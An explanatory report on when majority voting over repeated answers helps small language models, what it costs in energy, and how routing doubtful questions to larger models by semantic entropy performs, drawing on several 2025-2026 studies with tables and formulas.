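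When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more common. Voting can therefore help a model that usually gets a mathematics problem wrong, provided its wrong answers vary.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered each of 198 hard science questions at least 64 times. Voting raised its average accuracy from 34% to 37%, but lowered its chance of being right on 57% of the questions. The average hides this harm because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

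### What voting costs and gains below 3 billion parameters

Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, had Qwen2.5 1.5B answer 500 school word problems from GSM8K up to eight times each. They measured energy separately on 100 of the same problems, running the model on a data-center graphics chip that generated all the answers to a problem at once.

| Answers per problem | Right | Joules per problem | Joules per correct answer |
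|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4% | 596 | 1,160 |
| 4 | 61.2% | 802 | 1,310 |
| 8 | 69.8% | 975 | 1,397 |

Generating eight answers in one batch used only 64% more energy than generating one, because the chip reads the weights once for all eight. Generating them one after another used about 4,700 joules, which is 4.86 times as much as the batch and close to eight times as much as a single answer. Ten tries therefore use ten times the energy only when they are made one at a time.

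An 18-point gain for 64% more energy is worthwhile for many uses, but the smaller model still scored below Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and got 81.4% of the problems right with a single answer to each.

Phones can also save energy by generating several answers at once. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) ran Qwen2.5 models on the neural processor of a OnePlus 12. Parts of that processor sit idle when the phone generates one answer at a time. Eight simultaneous attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter model used less energy than one answer from the 3-billion-parameter model and reached similar accuracy in mathematics.

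That energy figure covers only generating the tries. A separate scorer with 1.5 billion parameters picked the best one, and running it takes more energy and memory. The smaller Qwen model occupied about 1.3 GB and the larger one 2.4 GB, so adding a scorer the same size as the smaller model would use up the memory saving.

Results for even smaller models are less encouraging. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a single answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, with a vote among five randomly sampled answers. Each row of the table covers 200 problems. The last two columns show how often voting corrected a wrong answer and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

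| Model and test | One answer | Vote of five | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 16-bit, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4-bit, GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 16-bit, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4-bit, GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

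Voting helped in seven of the eight combinations tested, by 1.5 to 7 points. In the eighth, the last row of the table, it gave 19 right answers instead of 25 in a single run, so the loss could be chance. The spoiled answers are a more consistent finding, since they appeared in all eight combinations.

In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. In roughly half of them, the right answer was among the five answers but lost the vote.

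The table also shows that voting doesn't recover the accuracy lost to quantization. With five votes, the 4-bit Qwen model got 24.5% of the word problems right, while the 16-bit version got 39.0% with a single answer. For Gemma, the figures were 17.5% and 37.5%. A developer choosing between more bits and more tries for a model this small should choose more bits, if the phone has room for them.

Voting only when a single answer looks doubtful saves much of the extra work. If a share v of the questions goes to a vote of N answers, and the original answer counts as one of the votes, the average number of answers per question is

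1 + (N − 1) × v

Yang and colleagues used signs such as the answer's token probabilities and the prompt's length to choose which questions to vote on. Compared with always voting, this generated 36% to 79% fewer answers and kept about 98% of the accuracy. The 98% figure is uncertain, because the lower end of its margin of error is between 76% and 86%. They also set the threshold for voting on the same questions they used to measure the results.

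Switching to a larger model improved accuracy on knowledge questions much more per unit of energy than voting did. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, tested Llama 3.2 1B on eight groups of subjects from MMLU, with up to 16 votes per question. Voting raised accuracy by 0 to 7 points and used 72% to 177% more energy. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by 18 to 38 points and used 36% to 65% more energy.

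Writing out its reasoning raised the small model's mathematics score from 11% to 31%, but used about 150 times as much energy. The larger model scored 39% without written reasoning. Each of the larger model's answers was a single token, so its energy disadvantage would grow with longer answers.

Researchers disagree about whether extra tries or a larger model is better in general. Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025), in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, found that extra computation at answer time can improve accuracy more per joule than a larger model does, especially on complex reasoning. *Kinetics* (2025), which uses a revised estimate of computing costs, concludes that earlier work overestimated the efficiency of small models. It recommends moving from a model below 14 billion parameters to a larger one before adding more tries. The measurements above suggest that both can be right. Extra tries are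 worthwhile when the device can generate them together and wrong answers tend to differ from one another, as in arithmetic, but they do little when the question depends on a fact the model hasn't stored.

### Errors that come back every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted the wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. It tested Llama models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

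The extra errors that small models make compared with larger ones mostly vary from one try to the next, so retrying can sometimes fix them. But models of any size also make some errors that no number of retries will fix.

Reasoning training may make voting less useful. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode on and off. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The model also made fewer errors with reasoning, so there was less for voting to correct. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of models, tests and ways of giving confident answers more weight, and none beat a plain majority vote by more than chance could explain. The smallest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, so the effect on smaller reasoning models is unknown.

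### Using disagreement to decide what to pass on

When answers to the same question differ, software can treat this as a warning and send the question to a larger model instead of choosing an answer by vote. This is one form of routing, which requires a signal that separates doubtful answers from sound ones. A confident tone is not a reliable signal, because training rewards models for guessing.

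Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested two candidates on models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters. One is token-level entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely. Mudgal paired each small model with a larger one and used five tests, making 35 combinations of pair and test. In 32 of them, average entropy was below 0.01 bits, and it was near zero whether the answers were right or wrong. Mudgal attributes this to small models giving very short answers, such as "A" or "Yes", and assigning each token a probability above 0.999.

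The other candidate, semantic entropy, applies the same formula to whole answers. The model answers each question five times, and the software groups answers with the same meaning. In one example, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered D, A, B, D and C to a multiple-choice question. The shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.92 bits, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to 2.32 for five different answers. This exceeded the threshold of 1.34 bits, so the question went to Qwen2.5 3B, which correctly answered B.

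The example also casts doubt on the token-level result. Mudgal reports a token entropy of zero for the same question, but if the model had given D a probability above 0.999, all five samples would have been D more than 99% of the time. Probably either the entropy measurement missed some of the model's uncertainty, or the single answer and the samples were generated with different settings. Roy and colleagues found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Mudgal's result is therefore weak evidence that token-level signals fail in small models generally.

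The table shows how routing by semantic entropy changed accuracy, averaged over the five tests.

| Small model | Larger model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | +18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | +20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | +5.0 |
| SmolLM2 360M | SmolLM2 1.7B | +3.0 |
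| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | −3.0 |

Pairs from different families gained 22 points on average, and pairs from the same family gained 7. Mudgal attributes the difference to the quality of the larger model, and the results support that. Both cross-family pairs used Phi-3.5-mini as the larger model, and Qwen2.5 0.5B gained slightly more from a larger model in its own family than from Phi-3.5-mini. A developer should therefore look for the best larger model that fits, regardless of who made it.

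Routing failed with Gemma 3 1B because the model kept giving the same answers, even when they were wrong. Its semantic entropy stayed near zero, too low for the software to pass questions on. Tan and colleagues found the same weakness in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied between attempts, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting repeated ones.

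A second model can catch some of these repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B had repeated one. Tan and colleagues' detector recognized repeated errors better when it was trained on the internal activity of a second model as well as the first, even if the second model had only 3 billion parameters.

Mudgal's gains are too uncertain to plan around. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, so one question was worth 2 to 5 points. Some small models also scored far below chance. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, Qwen2.5 0.5B got 5% to 8% and Llama 3.2 1B got 0%. Scores that low suggest that the software couldn't read many of the answers, so part of the gain from routing may come from the larger model's tidier format.

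Routing used more tokens than a single small-model answer in all 35 cases, typically about 640 per question compared with 2 to 120. Mudgal presents the method as a way to use computation where it matters most, not to reduce it. The results don't include the larger models' accuracy when they answered every question, so we can't tell whether routing was better than using the larger model alone.

### The energy of a two-model system

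Let S be the energy of one answer from the small model, B the energy of one from the larger model and r the share of questions passed on. If the software chooses a model before either has answered, the average energy per question is

(1 − r) × S + r × B

plus whatever the choice itself uses. If the small model first answers n times to reveal its uncertainty, the average is

n × S + r × B

The table assumes 100 joules per answer from a small model and 1,000 from a larger one. The five answers in the last column are generated one at a time.

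| Share passed on | Choice made beforehand | After one small answer | After five small answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 J | 200 J | 600 J |
| 30% | 370 J | 400 J | 800 J |
| 50% | 550 J | 600 J | 1,000 J |
| 80% | 820 J | 900 J | 1,300 J |

Checking the small model's answers first saves energy only if r, the share of questions passed on, is below 1 − n × S/B, where n is the number of small-model answers per question and S and B are the energy the small and large models use per answer. With five answers and these energy figures, the system stops saving energy once it passes on half of the questions. In one of Mudgal's tests, SmolLM2 360M passed on 80%.

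The saving also disappears if the two models are too close in size. On a desktop, Zähl and colleagues measured 99 joules per answer for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 377 for Qwen2.5 3B. Five separate answers from the smaller model would take 495 joules, more than one answer from the larger model, even if no questions were passed on. Generating the five together could cut this to roughly 140 joules, if the savings that Kashaniyan and Jannesari measured carry over. The system would then save energy if it passed on fewer than about 63% of the questions.

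A confidence signal should also do better than picking questions at random. If the small model is right on 50% of questions and the larger one on 90%, passing a random 30% of questions to the larger one already raises accuracy to 62%. Spending energy on finding doubtful answers is only worthwhile if it raises accuracy further than that.

### How much routing could save

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated routing on a much larger scale, with 80.2 million questions over 24 hours. Four models, all above this report's limit of 3 billion parameters, ran on a Mac with Apple's M4 Max chip: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20B. Questions they couldn't handle went to the larger Qwen3-235B, on a data-center chip that processed 16 questions at once. The table shows the savings compared with sending every question to the large model.

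| Router | Energy | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The low end of the headline 60% to 80% range is therefore for a router that is right 80% of the time, and the high end is for a perfect one. The 80%-accurate router achieves four-fifths of the perfect router's energy saving. Saad-Falcon and colleagues consider that accuracy realistic because earlier routers reached 70% to 85%.

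The energy savings depend heavily on the size of the model being replaced. The perfect router kept 80.7% of the questions on the Mac and saved 80.4% of the energy. If the large model uses about as much energy on easy questions as on hard ones, the formula above implies that a local answer used less than 1% of the energy of a remote one. If a local answer used a tenth as much energy as a remote one, the saving would fall to about 73%. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter model on the same phone would save much less.

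The simulation also assumes that every misrouted question goes to the large model, so a router's mistakes never reduce quality. A real router would also leave some hard questions with a small model. About 81 of every 100 questions suit the local models. A router that is right 80% of the time on both easy and hard questions would send about 16 of those 81 to the large model, which wastes energy, and leave about 4 of the other 19 with a local model, which would get them wrong.
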